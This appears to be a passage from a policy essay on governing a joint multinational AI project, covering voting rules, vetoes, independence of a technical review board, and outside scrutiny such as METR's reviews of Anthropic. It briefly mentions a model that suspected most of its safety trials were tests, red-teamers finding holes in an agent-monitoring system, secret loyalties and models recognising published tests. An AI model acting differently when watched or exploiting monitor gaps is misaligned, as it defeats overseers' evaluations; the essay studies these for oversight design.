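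Other clauses have the same weakness. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, needs the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. A finding that someone has broken the agreement also needs both countries' agreement. The draft's main protection against such blocking is that each country keeps watching the other with its own intelligence service and may act against a dangerous project itself, by force as a last resort. That might deter cheating, but relying on it in place of a vote is dangerous.

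The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a better rule, under which UN sanctions would return 30 days after a participant complained of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but the veto would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. An AI agreement could similarly let its technical body impose emergency limits on its own, and keep them in force unless every Council member voted to end them. States would have to trust that body more than MIRI's draft requires, which is probably why the draft gives them a veto.

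### Traded votes and unequal stakes

Governments usually weigh more than the facts when they vote. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rises by 59 per cent while it holds a temporary seat on the Security Council. Germany might likewise support the run at 10^28 FLOP in return for a data centre, and the Netherlands in return for relief from export controls.

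Trading votes can be useful, because it lets a state give way on something it hardly cares about and get its way on something vital. But when states vote on whether a model is safe, a traded vote carries no information about the answer. Suppose three of the nine states have promised to vote yes whatever the evidence. A two-thirds rule then needs only three more votes from the other six, and the chance of a false approval rises from 2.5 to 26 per cent. Under simple majority, it rises from 9.9 to 58 per cent. Under unanimity, it would stay below 0.1 per cent, but a state willing to trade its vote could demand the most in return, because every vote is essential.

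Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting as a remedy in theory. Each state buys votes on an issue, and the total price is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, states buy more votes on the issues that matter most to them, without having to strike deals. Posner and Sykes accept that the system may be too unusual to adopt soon. Quadratic voting also measures how much a state cares about the result, and a government can care intensely about a run and still be wrong about its safety. The system might therefore suit decisions about sharing the project's profits better than decisions about scaling.

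The nine have unequal stakes as well as unequal votes. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) gives two reasons to let large states have more votes. They have more people who will live with the consequences, and if they are outvoted too often, they may withdraw their cooperation or try to undo decisions behind the scenes. An example of the second is the Kassebaum Amendment of 1985, in which the US Congress cut American payments to the United Nations unless countries' votes on the budget matched their contributions. In 1986, the General Assembly agreed to work towards consensus on the budget, which gave the United States, the largest contributor, much of the influence it wanted.

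The first reason supports weighting votes by population, but MacAskill's plan weights them by equity. Americans make up about 45 per cent of the nine countries' people, so a population rule would give the United States by far the largest vote but not a majority. Weighting by equity also distorts incentives. A catastrophe would be as likely to kill a New Zealander as an American, but an American's share of the project's profits would be about four times that of the average citizen of the other eight founders. Americans would also have paid more, but if the project were enormously profitable, the United States, which could approve a run alone, would gain the most per person from taking the risk.

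Small states know that powerful ones can outvote them, so they often ask for an exit clause before joining. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses are more common where states decide by weighted or majority voting than where they require unanimity. An unhappy member can leave most organisations without harming the rest, but a state that left an AI agreement could start training frontier models itself. Fear of this might persuade the others to approve a training run they had doubts about. Under the draft that MIRI summarises, a state must give 12 months' notice, and the others may use that time to make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. A large power might not cooperate, so its threat to leave would still influence the others.

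### Deadlock over continual learning

In *AI 2040*, the 2031 dispute over continual learning (AI that keeps learning on the job) ends when Xi Jinping accepts a ban on condition that the United States adopts the same one. If neither president had given way, the outcome would have depended on whether the rules required both governments' consent to ban a new technique or to allow it. The Chinese company could have carried on with its work under the first rule but not the second. Plan A is closer to the first rule, because companies may use a new technique until enough governments agree that it is unsafe.

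MIRI's draft uses the second arrangement for all but small training runs. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and either the United States or China can veto an addition. Continual learning would not be on the list in 2031, so the Chinese company would have to persuade the Americans before using it at scale. The two presidents might still argue, but nobody would deploy the technique in the meantime.

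A third country could break a tie, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that neither the United States nor China would be likely to allow it. It says China would object to a group of democracies that could outvote it, and any procedure acceptable to one side would tend to be unacceptable to the other. That may be too pessimistic. In 1981, two years after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, Iran and the United States set up a tribunal with three judges from each country and three from elsewhere, and it has since decided thousands of claims. But those claims were mostly about money and past events, and neither government had to let the neutral judges decide what its most important industry could build next.

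Plan A's last resort is that each side can destroy the other's AI data centres, but would lose its own in return. A critic points out that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear signal, since radar can detect missiles after launch. Under Plan A, the signal would be a verdict from experts known for disagreeing with each other. A threat to wreck both economies is also hard to believe in a dispute over one company's research, so it would do little to end an ordinary deadlock.

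Under Plan A, governments would handle each dispute as it came. Voting weights would be very hard to negotiate in advance, because each side would know who gained from them. A default for when governments disagree might be easier to negotiate, because neither side can be sure whose company will make the next alarming discovery. A default of refusal would let either government block a harmless technique or withhold approval until it gets a trade concession, while a default of permission would let either keep a dangerous technique in use.

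## Protecting technical verdicts from member-state pressure

Voting rules help only if the voters get honest information. A government that expects to lose the vote on the 10^28 FLOP run may find it easier to influence the review board's report, so that the other eight states vote on evidence it has shaped. The usual defence is to have experts judge how likely harm is and someone else judge whether that likelihood is acceptable.

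### Assessment and management

American regulators faced this problem with chemicals suspected of causing cancer. Scientists, companies and campaigners attacked their decisions on substances such as saccharin and asbestos, and some critics wanted to move the scientific work to a separate body. Congress ordered a study, which the National Research Council published as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). It distinguished risk assessment, which uses the available facts to estimate harm, from risk management, which weighs that estimate against costs and politics to choose what to do.

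The committee wanted every agency to keep assessment and management clearly distinct, because people stop trusting an assessment if they think politics has shaped it. But it advised against putting them in separate organisations. Assessors need to know which options the managers are considering, and managers need to hear directly how weak the evidence is. A separate body would also respond more slowly. And the main problem was a shortage of data, which reorganisation would not fix. The committee had compared four agencies and found no clear advantage in any one structure, although it admitted that such different agencies were hard to compare.

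It preferred procedural safeguards. Under its recommendations, which the National Academies publish online, an agency would write a full assessment before any major decision and make it public. A panel of outside scientists with access to all the agency's data would review the assessment before the agency announced a plan, because agencies listen less to criticism afterwards. Nobody could review a substance on which they or their employer had taken a public position. The panel's criticism would not bind the agency, but the agency would have to answer any important points.

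Hastings-Woodhouse discusses the 1983 study and goes further, proposing a risk-monitoring team that only estimates risk. At each checkpoint, the team would report the probability of each bad outcome that could result from moving to the next, along with the total risk of catastrophe and of human extinction. It would also forecast several steps ahead. Other people would decide which safety research to pursue, whether to train a model and when to open talks with a rival government. Weekly meetings with the safety and compliance teams would preserve the communication that the 1983 committee feared losing. She argues for this separation because the stakes are high and geopolitics could distort people's view of the risk. She concedes that nobody has an established method for making such forecasts.

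Her proposal suits the nine better than it would have suited the chemical regulators, who had many substances to assess. The nine might decide on one scaling step a year, so they can wait for a slow answer. The team should answer to the review board, though, because a project director who controls its staff could influence its estimates. The committee's point about data still holds, since a separate team will know only what the developers let it learn about the successor.

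### One set of tests, several answers

The National Research Council committee also recognised that assessment is never purely factual. Where data are missing, assessors have to choose an assumption, for example about how to infer the effect of a low dose from experiments with high ones. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy", to distinguish them from the wider political choices that managers make.

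The nine board members would face such choices immediately. The present model completed 3,000 trials without a failure, but it suspected a test in 2,880 of them. The table shows the highest failure rate consistent with those results, depending on which trials the board counts and the confidence level it requires.

| Trials counted | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
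| All 3,000 | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| The 120 in which the model suspected nothing | 0.6% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

The lowest and highest figures from the same tests differ by a factor of more than 100. Whether to count the suspicious trials is an unsettled scientific question, but the level of confidence to require is partly a value judgement. Suppose the nine have set a limit of 1 per cent. Counting only the 120 trials, the board can be about 70 per cent confident that the model is below the limit. Whether that is enough depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal.

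A member that wanted the run could therefore get its way without disputing any facts, by persuading the board to report the model's most likely failure rate instead of a cautious upper limit. The committee addressed this problem for chemicals with "inference guidelines", which state in advance which assumption assessors will use when the data are inadequate, but let them depart from it for good scientific reasons. The nine could write similar guidelines for AI. Before the developers apply, the states would choose the confidence level and the board would choose which trials count. The board should also publish the whole table so delegates can see how much the verdict depends on each choice.

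### How governments put pressure on experts

Governments can influence a board by choosing or removing its members. In 2000, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons unanimously re-elected its director-general, José Bustani. Two years later, under pressure from the United States, they dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003, but by then he had been replaced. A fixed term is weak protection if the states can end it by a vote. The nine could allow only an independent tribunal to remove a reviewer, and only for misconduct. They could also rule out second terms, so that no reviewer has to please a government to be reappointed.

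Governments can also influence a review board through its funding, particularly when they can withhold it year by year. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point out that the United Nations gave its new annual forum on AI no extra money from the regular budget, so the forum depends on voluntary contributions. A review board funded that way could lose a large donor after one unwelcome verdict, which is another reason to fix its budget for several years.

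Secondment is a less obvious source of pressure. Governments often lend officials to international bodies, and an official who expects to return home has a career to protect there. The UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons in the 1990s depended on staff lent and paid by governments. After reports in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq, the commission's successor put its inspectors on the UN payroll. The nine will probably have to borrow some people, because few are qualified, but the board could pay them itself and keep them off questions in which their own government has a special interest. Independence of this kind may also improve the work, since organisations with autonomous secretariats scored better at solving problems in the staff survey that Forethought cites.

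Whoever holds the data can influence a verdict without approaching any reviewer. The country that hosts the data centres could delay a visit, classify a log or release only the successful tests. The board should therefore have its own copy of the test records, made as the tests run. If a state or developer withholds something the board has asked for, the board should treat any claim that depends on it as unproven. A state that wants the training run approved would then have a reason to cooperate.

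Finally, governments can edit the summary, which is often all that ministers read. The best-known procedure for this is that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes the IPCC's work as scientifically independent except at the final stage, when government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. According to *Changing climate change*, large developing countries including China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage in September 2013 on the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes a given level. The scientists had expected resistance and had prepared the underlying chapter carefully. The passage survived, though it was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved.

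In 2014, however, governments removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income from another IPCC summary, although the graphs remained in the full report. Editing can also make a text vague without removing anything. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of an IPCC lead author, suggests that writers may avoid clear statements because they expect criticism.

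As *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* explains, governments that have approved every line also agree to accept the reports as definitive, so they can't easily disown the science later. This is an advantage when the aim is to persuade nearly 200 countries over decades. But the nine governments need a verdict on one training run, and a sentence they can all accept may be too vague to support a yes or a no.

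International reports on AI give governments less control over the text. About 30 countries nominate advisers who comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, but the writers have the final say. The General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI for three years from the Secretary-General's list, and they serve in a personal capacity. Governments discuss the panel's findings at the annual forum, which Camelli and de Mooij describe as non-negotiating. Governments can therefore influence the panel more easily through appointments than by editing its reports. But neither body rules on anything a government urgently wants to do, so neither has faced the pressure that a board with power over a training run would.

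The nine board members could copy the Bengio arrangement and let states comment in writing. The board would publish the comments and its replies, write its own summary, and release the verdict before the states vote. Some details would have to stay secret, but the board could still publish its risk estimate, its confidence and any dissents. A government that wanted a different verdict would then have to argue for it openly.

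### Votes after the scientists have reported

European Union governments have long voted on products that scientists have already judged safe. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses each genetically modified crop, the European Commission drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it. Adopting or rejecting the draft takes a qualified majority, currently 55 per cent of the states with 65 per cent of the population. According to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015), the states had never reached a qualified majority for or against a draft since the present law took effect. In an informal vote on one type of maize in 2014, 19 states were against, 5 were in favour and 4 abstained, which was not enough to reject it. Such deadlock is unusual, since only 82 of the 1,946 committee votes on all subjects in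 2012 ended without a result.

When the states deadlock, the Commission has to decide. It is not allowed to leave an application open forever, and it has not felt able to justify an EU-wide ban on a product that EFSA considers safe. Deadlock over food and animal feed has therefore regularly led to approval.

This was still happening in 2026. EFSA found a maize called T25 as safe as ordinary maize, but member states voted twice without reaching a majority. The European Parliament objected in February, and the Commission renewed the authorisation anyway in March, according to the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). In June the Commission renewed the authorisation of another maize after two more deadlocked votes. Parliament objected again in *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026), complaining of a "persistent democratic deficit".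 It had already passed 98 such objections since 2014. The Commission proposed new voting rules in 2017, but governments and Parliament never adopted them, and it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The two sides disagree about whether the dispute is scientific. The European Commission found that most governments' objections had little to do with science and reflected national concerns beyond safety. But the Commission had its own approvals to defend, and the European Parliament argues that EFSA omitted long-term toxicity studies and a detailed analysis of cumulative effects. Members also object to importing maize bred to survive a weedkiller that European farmers are not allowed to use. This objection is about fairness to farmers, and EFSA could not have settled it with better toxicology.

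Since 2015, an EU member state has been able to ban the growing of an approved crop on its own territory for reasons other than health or environmental risk. A government that dislikes a crop can therefore say so without presenting its dislike as a scientific finding. The nine could likewise state non-scientific objections openly, but they could not rely on an opt-out, because it would not protect a member from a catastrophe that begins in another member's data centre.

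A narrow vote can also set a standard that some governments still reject. In July 2012, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, voted 69 to 67, with 7 abstentions, to adopt the safety limits its scientific advisers had recommended for ractopamine in meat. The drug makes pigs and cattle leaner. The European Union and China kept their bans. A government can keep out foreign pork after losing a vote, but a state that lost the vote on the 10^28 FLOP run could do little except leave the project or use a kill switch.

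### Rulings that stand unless everyone objects

The World Trade Organization (WTO) protects its experts' verdicts much more strongly. Under the earlier trade agreement, a ruling took effect only if all members accepted it, so the country that lost could block it. Since 1995, members have adopted each ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, which has never happened.

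The pressure then moved to appointments. The United States, which had several complaints about the WTO's appeal judges, began blocking new ones in 2017, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear an appeal. A country that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one can hear. If the nine protect their board's verdicts but let one member block appointments, they should expect the same. To prevent this, a retiring reviewer could stay until a successor arrives, or an outside academy could fill any seat left empty for six months. If the board still fell below its minimum size, no training run should go ahead. A state that wanted to scale would then gain nothing by blocking appointments, although a state that wanted to stop all scaling might.

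The WTO rule would be dangerous if the nine governments applied it to approvals, because eight could object to a run and still lose. It would be safer for refusals, which would stand unless all nine agreed to set them aside. But the rule works in trade disputes because one party always has a reason to defend the ruling. All nine might want the new model, and then none would defend the board's refusal.

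### A veto in one direction

A better rule would let the nine states refuse a step that the board has cleared, but not approve one that it has rejected. Suppose the board is wrong 10 per cent of the time, whether a run is safe or unsafe. The states vote by a two-thirds rule, with the error rates calculated earlier for nine judges who are each wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the board and the states err independently, the results are as follows.

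| Rule | False approval | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The board decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| The states decide and the board only advises | 2.5% | 27% |
| Either can approve | 12% | 2.7% |
| Both must approve | 0.25% | 34% |

Requiring approval from both the board and the member states cuts false approvals to a tenth of what the states would allow on their own, and adds only about seven percentage points to false refusals. But if the states copy the board, both error rates return to 10 per cent. Publishing the board's verdict before the vote makes copying more likely, so each delegation should submit its own written finding before it sees the board's.

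The rule departs from the 1983 study, whose committee thought an agency had to keep authority over its own actions. But the committee also made an exception that supports the rule. It saw less need for prior review when an agency was acting urgently to reduce people's exposure to a dangerous substance, so in an emergency the agency could restrict the substance immediately and have its assessment reviewed afterwards. A refusal to scale also keeps a possible danger away from people while experts still disagree.

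States that refuse a run the board has cleared should give written reasons, but the reasons need not be scientific. A government might fear unemployment, or think the project is making one member too powerful. If the treaty accepted only technical objections, governments with other worries would have a motive to invent technical ones, and the board would spend its time answering them.

Governments could still bypass the board by raising the acceptable level of risk until the rejected run passed. Raising the limit should therefore require a supermajority and apply only to later applications. Developers could reapply for the same run under the new limit, but only after a fixed waiting period. Because the board could also refuse a run by mistake, developers should be able to appeal to a second panel whose members played no part in the first decision. States should be able to submit written evidence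 to that panel but have no other role in the appeal.

### The democratic objection

Many people will feel that a few unelected experts should not have this much power. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that people are entitled to rule because they know more. A patient, for example, has the right to refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends. On this view, the board's knowledge does not give it the right to accept a chance of catastrophe on everyone's behalf.

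This is a good objection to letting the board approve a run by itself. It also explains much of the European Parliament's anger, since a favourable scientific opinion followed by a deadlocked vote has repeatedly led to approval. The objection is weaker if the board can only block runs, because elected governments must then vote for every run that goes ahead, and the board can never commit the public to a risk.

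The states would set the limit that the board applies, and they could change it for later applications. This is a reply to critics who say that refusing a run is also a choice made for other people, since delay causes deaths too, and that nobody elected the reviewers who caused the delay. Legislatures delegate similarly when they give a central bank an inflation target and forbid ministers to set interest rates, because they expect to be tempted later. A government that has spent billions on chips will be tempted to approve the run that uses them.

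Delegation is harder to defend when the experts' instructions are vague. If the nine told their board only to make sure a run was "safe", the reviewers would be setting the acceptable risk themselves, and the objection would succeed. The states should also have to renew the limit and the confidence level every few years, so that voters who dislike the numbers can elect governments that will change them.

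People outside the nine countries have no such remedy. They have no more say in a vote by nine governments than in a verdict by nine scientists, so the democratic objection applies to the states as well as to the board. The states could let other countries nominate some of the reviewers. At least one person with the power to stop the run would then not owe the job to a government that wanted the run to go ahead, though this would not amount to consent.

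## Outside scrutiny of a secret project

People in other countries could judge the 10^28 FLOP run for themselves if they had the evidence, but a joint project would have good reasons to hide much of it. Its most valuable secret would be the model's weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without the project's safeguards or retrain it for another purpose, and the files would probably fit on a few portable drives. Some test results are also dangerous to publish, since a full account of how a model helped design a pathogen might help someone repeat the work.

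Algorithms are harder to guard than weights, because a researcher can remember an important idea and pass it on. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, which probably saved its scientists a year or two. The Americans had accepted Britain's word that he was reliable. In a project with nine member states, each would depend on the other eight to vet their own people.

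These dangers don't justify keeping everything equally secret. A rival would learn a great deal about how to build the present model from its training recipe, but almost nothing from how often the model sabotages its overseers' work. If officials classify both, they hide the safety evidence from critics as well as from spies.

### What each form of access reveals

The table lists six forms of access, roughly from weakest to strongest.

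| Access | What an outsider can find out | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | What the project claims | Whether the evidence supports it |
| Redacted safety case | How the argument works | Whether the missing evidence points the same way |
| Questions to staff | Facts nobody wrote down, and how sure the staff are | Anything the outsider doesn't think to ask |
| Tests on the model | How the model and its safeguards respond to the outsider's own tests | How training produced that behaviour |
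| Full internal data under clearance | Failed tests, discarded results and training records | Anything the project never measured |
| Independent replication | Whether other people get the same result | Mistakes that both teams make |

Readers of a summary have to trust whoever chose its contents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed the alarming admissions in Anthropic's 186-page public report of August 2026, but only on the presumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

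Questions can help show whether a good test result is misleading. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" before the release of GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made the evaluators more confident in their measurements. But staff can only describe problems they know about, so a questionnaire would probably have missed the flaws that outsiders found at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Updates* page describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI and also found new flaws.

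Outsiders who have internal data can test the developer's argument as well as its model. METR (2026) noted that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey of how staff used its models. After seeing some of that evidence, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. For an earlier report on sabotage, Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both drafts can check whether the deletions change the argument.

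Replication is the strongest check, but nobody could replicate the 10^28 FLOP run without taking the same risk again. Outsiders could repeat the tests on the current model, redo the analysis from the raw data, or train a much smaller model with the same recipe.

Who selects the evidence can matter more than how much there is. Suppose the project has 1,000 test records, 20 of which show serious failures. If the developers pick 100 to release, they can leave out all 20. If an outsider picks 100 at random, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one shows a serious failure.

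### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The nine states would need to know this about their own project too, because a model that speeds up research leaves less time to check its successor.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's review of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The reviewers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. However, AI companies give it free use of their models.

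Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the evaluators controlled their own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

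Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table compares that judgement with the benchmark evidence that readers can see.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
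| Anthropic's combined score from many benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A reader with only the last three rows could reasonably believe that progress had hardly sped up or that it had nearly tripled. Even those rows depend partly on METR's access. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to maintain.

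Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, but Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that their reasons are missing. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. According to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress is also missing. Readers therefore cannot check what is driving the acceleration or whether anything is likely to stop it, which is what they would most need to know to make a forecast.

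METR also compared Anthropic's public account with its private one. Anthropic wrote in its public August report, as Brinsa recounts, that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

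METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR judged that the report had understated the acceleration, and that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. In the week the review appeared, Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" its separate threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had already met that second threshold.

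Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the assessment harder to check. Anthropic's defence is reasonable, because an explanation of why research has sped up may also show others how to speed up theirs. It is less persuasive when a company alone decides which details are too sensitive, since some of those details may also embarrass it.

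Clearance doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. In the spring, METR assessed the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaping human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* reached its conclusions without relying on important redacted information, except where noted. The nine's developers could probably publish most of their sabotage tests too. Their forecast of the successor's abilities would be harder to publish, because it depends on how efficient their algorithms are.

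METR also took nearly four months to publish its assessment of the mid-July models, which came out in November. A company moving at twice the old pace makes more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. A review for the nine would have to finish before the vote. Otherwise, the project might be using the next model by the time anyone learned what was wrong with the last one.

### What a verdict is worth without the evidence

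Without METR's access, the public would not have learned that Anthropic's private estimate was so close to two. But readers had to rely on the evaluators' judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words, and some critics do not trust that judgement.

In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. It also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

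The cost of this distrust depends on the verdict. Suppose a reader thinks the run at 10^28 FLOP is as likely to be safe as unsafe. An independent reviewer would be right 90 per cent of the time, but the reader sees a 30 per cent chance that this reviewer would approve anything. The probability that the run is safe, given an approval, is then

(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.93 / 1.30

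or about 72 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the reader trusted the reviewer completely. A refusal loses none of its force, because only an independent reviewer would refuse. The reader can be 90 per cent sure that the run is unsafe.

By the same logic, METR's criticism of the August report deserves more weight than praise would have. But the criticism was an imperfect test of METR's independence, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like faster progress even if it alarms regulators.

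A review board that wants people to trust its approvals therefore needs to show them as much evidence as it can. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, companies can learn from competitors' safety practices, which are seldom shared in private, scientists who gain little from faster progress can join the debate, and everyone can see which evaluators are competent. Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or disprove.

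The developers' power to redact is the easiest part of Anthropic's arrangement to change. In the nine governments' project, a separate officer could hear from both the developers and the evaluators, and allow a deletion only if publishing the material would help someone build or misuse a model. Evaluators would keep the right to announce which conclusions depend on the deleted material. All nine governments should see the unredacted report anyway, since the project has no commercial secrets to protect from its own members. Mowshowitz similarly suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full version of METR's assessment.

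### Total research transparency

Plan A would end most of the secrecy. As Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies would publish what happens in their frontier training data centres, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Conversations with customers would stay private. The weights would stay secret, even from researchers, but outsiders could run almost any experiment that a company's own staff could.

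Cotra bases her case for this on her experience running METR's spring assessment. Her team had to show in advance that each question had an obvious link to misalignment, so it could not just ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the material, and new considerations came up as soon as they could talk to others. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

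With full transparency, nobody would need to predict which facts will matter. Cotra thinks rules would also be easier to enforce, because researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and a motive to find fault, could see directly whether a developer was complying. Outsiders could also look for secret loyalties, which a company might train into models that governments later depend on. She nevertheless expects the world to settle on a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, because full transparency would require companies to give up immensely valuable property and the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

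Critics object first that publication spreads capabilities. A covert project might have a hundredth of the leader's compute and algorithms two years out of date. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the old algorithms widen the project's disadvantage by a factor of eight, from 100 to 800. Publication would cut it back to 100. Someone might also use a new technique to make existing open-weight models much more dangerous, and inspections of large data centres would not detect this.

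Plan A's supporters answer that many improvements work only with huge amounts of compute, and that others, such as large libraries of practice tasks, are hard to copy. They also expect companies to invest less in new algorithms once they cannot keep the profits. This expectation is doubtful as a general rule, because Google researchers freely published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it.

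Publication also cannot be undone. If the agreement collapsed, Plan A's governments could destroy data centres built since it began, but they could not make a published algorithm secret again. This is a serious weakness in a plan that aims to keep progress reversible. It is also a reason to disclose less at first, because a regime can always publish more later.

Transparency also conflicts with security. Each additional person who can run experiments on a model gives thieves another possible way to reach it, and an attacker who has read a full description of the monitoring system knows where to look for gaps. Future models may also learn to recognise tests that have been published. Evaluators could withhold some tests until they have been used, but that would be an exception to total transparency.

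The case for publishing algorithms is stronger under Plan A, which is meant to bring many countries to the frontier together, than under MacAskill's joint project, which depends on its lead to gain time. A joint project could still publish its alignment methods and most of its safety results. Some alignment methods also improve capabilities, so the officer who rules on deletions would face hard cases.

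### Cleared panels

A panel of outsiders with clearance could examine what the project cannot publish. The US government tried this in 1993 with the Clipper chip, a device that encrypted telephone calls but let police with legal authority decrypt them. Its cipher, Skipjack, was secret, so the government invited five outside cryptographers to study it. They reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking it.

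A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the mechanism that gave the police access. After the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, academics soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, though nobody has published a practical attack on the whole cipher. The panel's answer held up, but it didn't cover the part of the system that had the important flaw. A panel reviewing the run at 10^28 FLOP should therefore set its own scope.

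Someone outside the project should also choose the panel's members. The national academies of countries outside the nine could do this, but a government could still exclude critics by denying them security clearance. In 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Robert Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing that partly concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and the government did not annul the decision until 2022. Candidates for the panel would need a right of appeal to a body that no single member country controls.

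### Review teams from rival states

Teams from rival member states have a stronger motive to find fault than teams of friendly experts. Argentina and Brazil, which had both pursued secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Inspectors can also do their job without seeing everything. Brazil hid the centrifuges at one enrichment plant behind panels, and in 2004 it agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency on a way to verify the use of nuclear material without giving inspectors a full view of the machines.

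A regime that included the United States and China could use the same approach for containment, since a Chinese engineer can check the cables leaving an American data centre without learning how the model inside works. It would work much less well for checking a training recipe, which an inspector could memorise. Rivals may also invent faults to delay each other, so the review board should give more weight to a flaw the team can demonstrate than to a general objection.

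### Rewards for finding flaws

In 2016 the US Defense Department invited outsiders to attack five of its public websites for money. They found 138 flaws that the department accepted as genuine, and the exercise cost about $150,000 in total. The department kept its most sensitive systems out of it.

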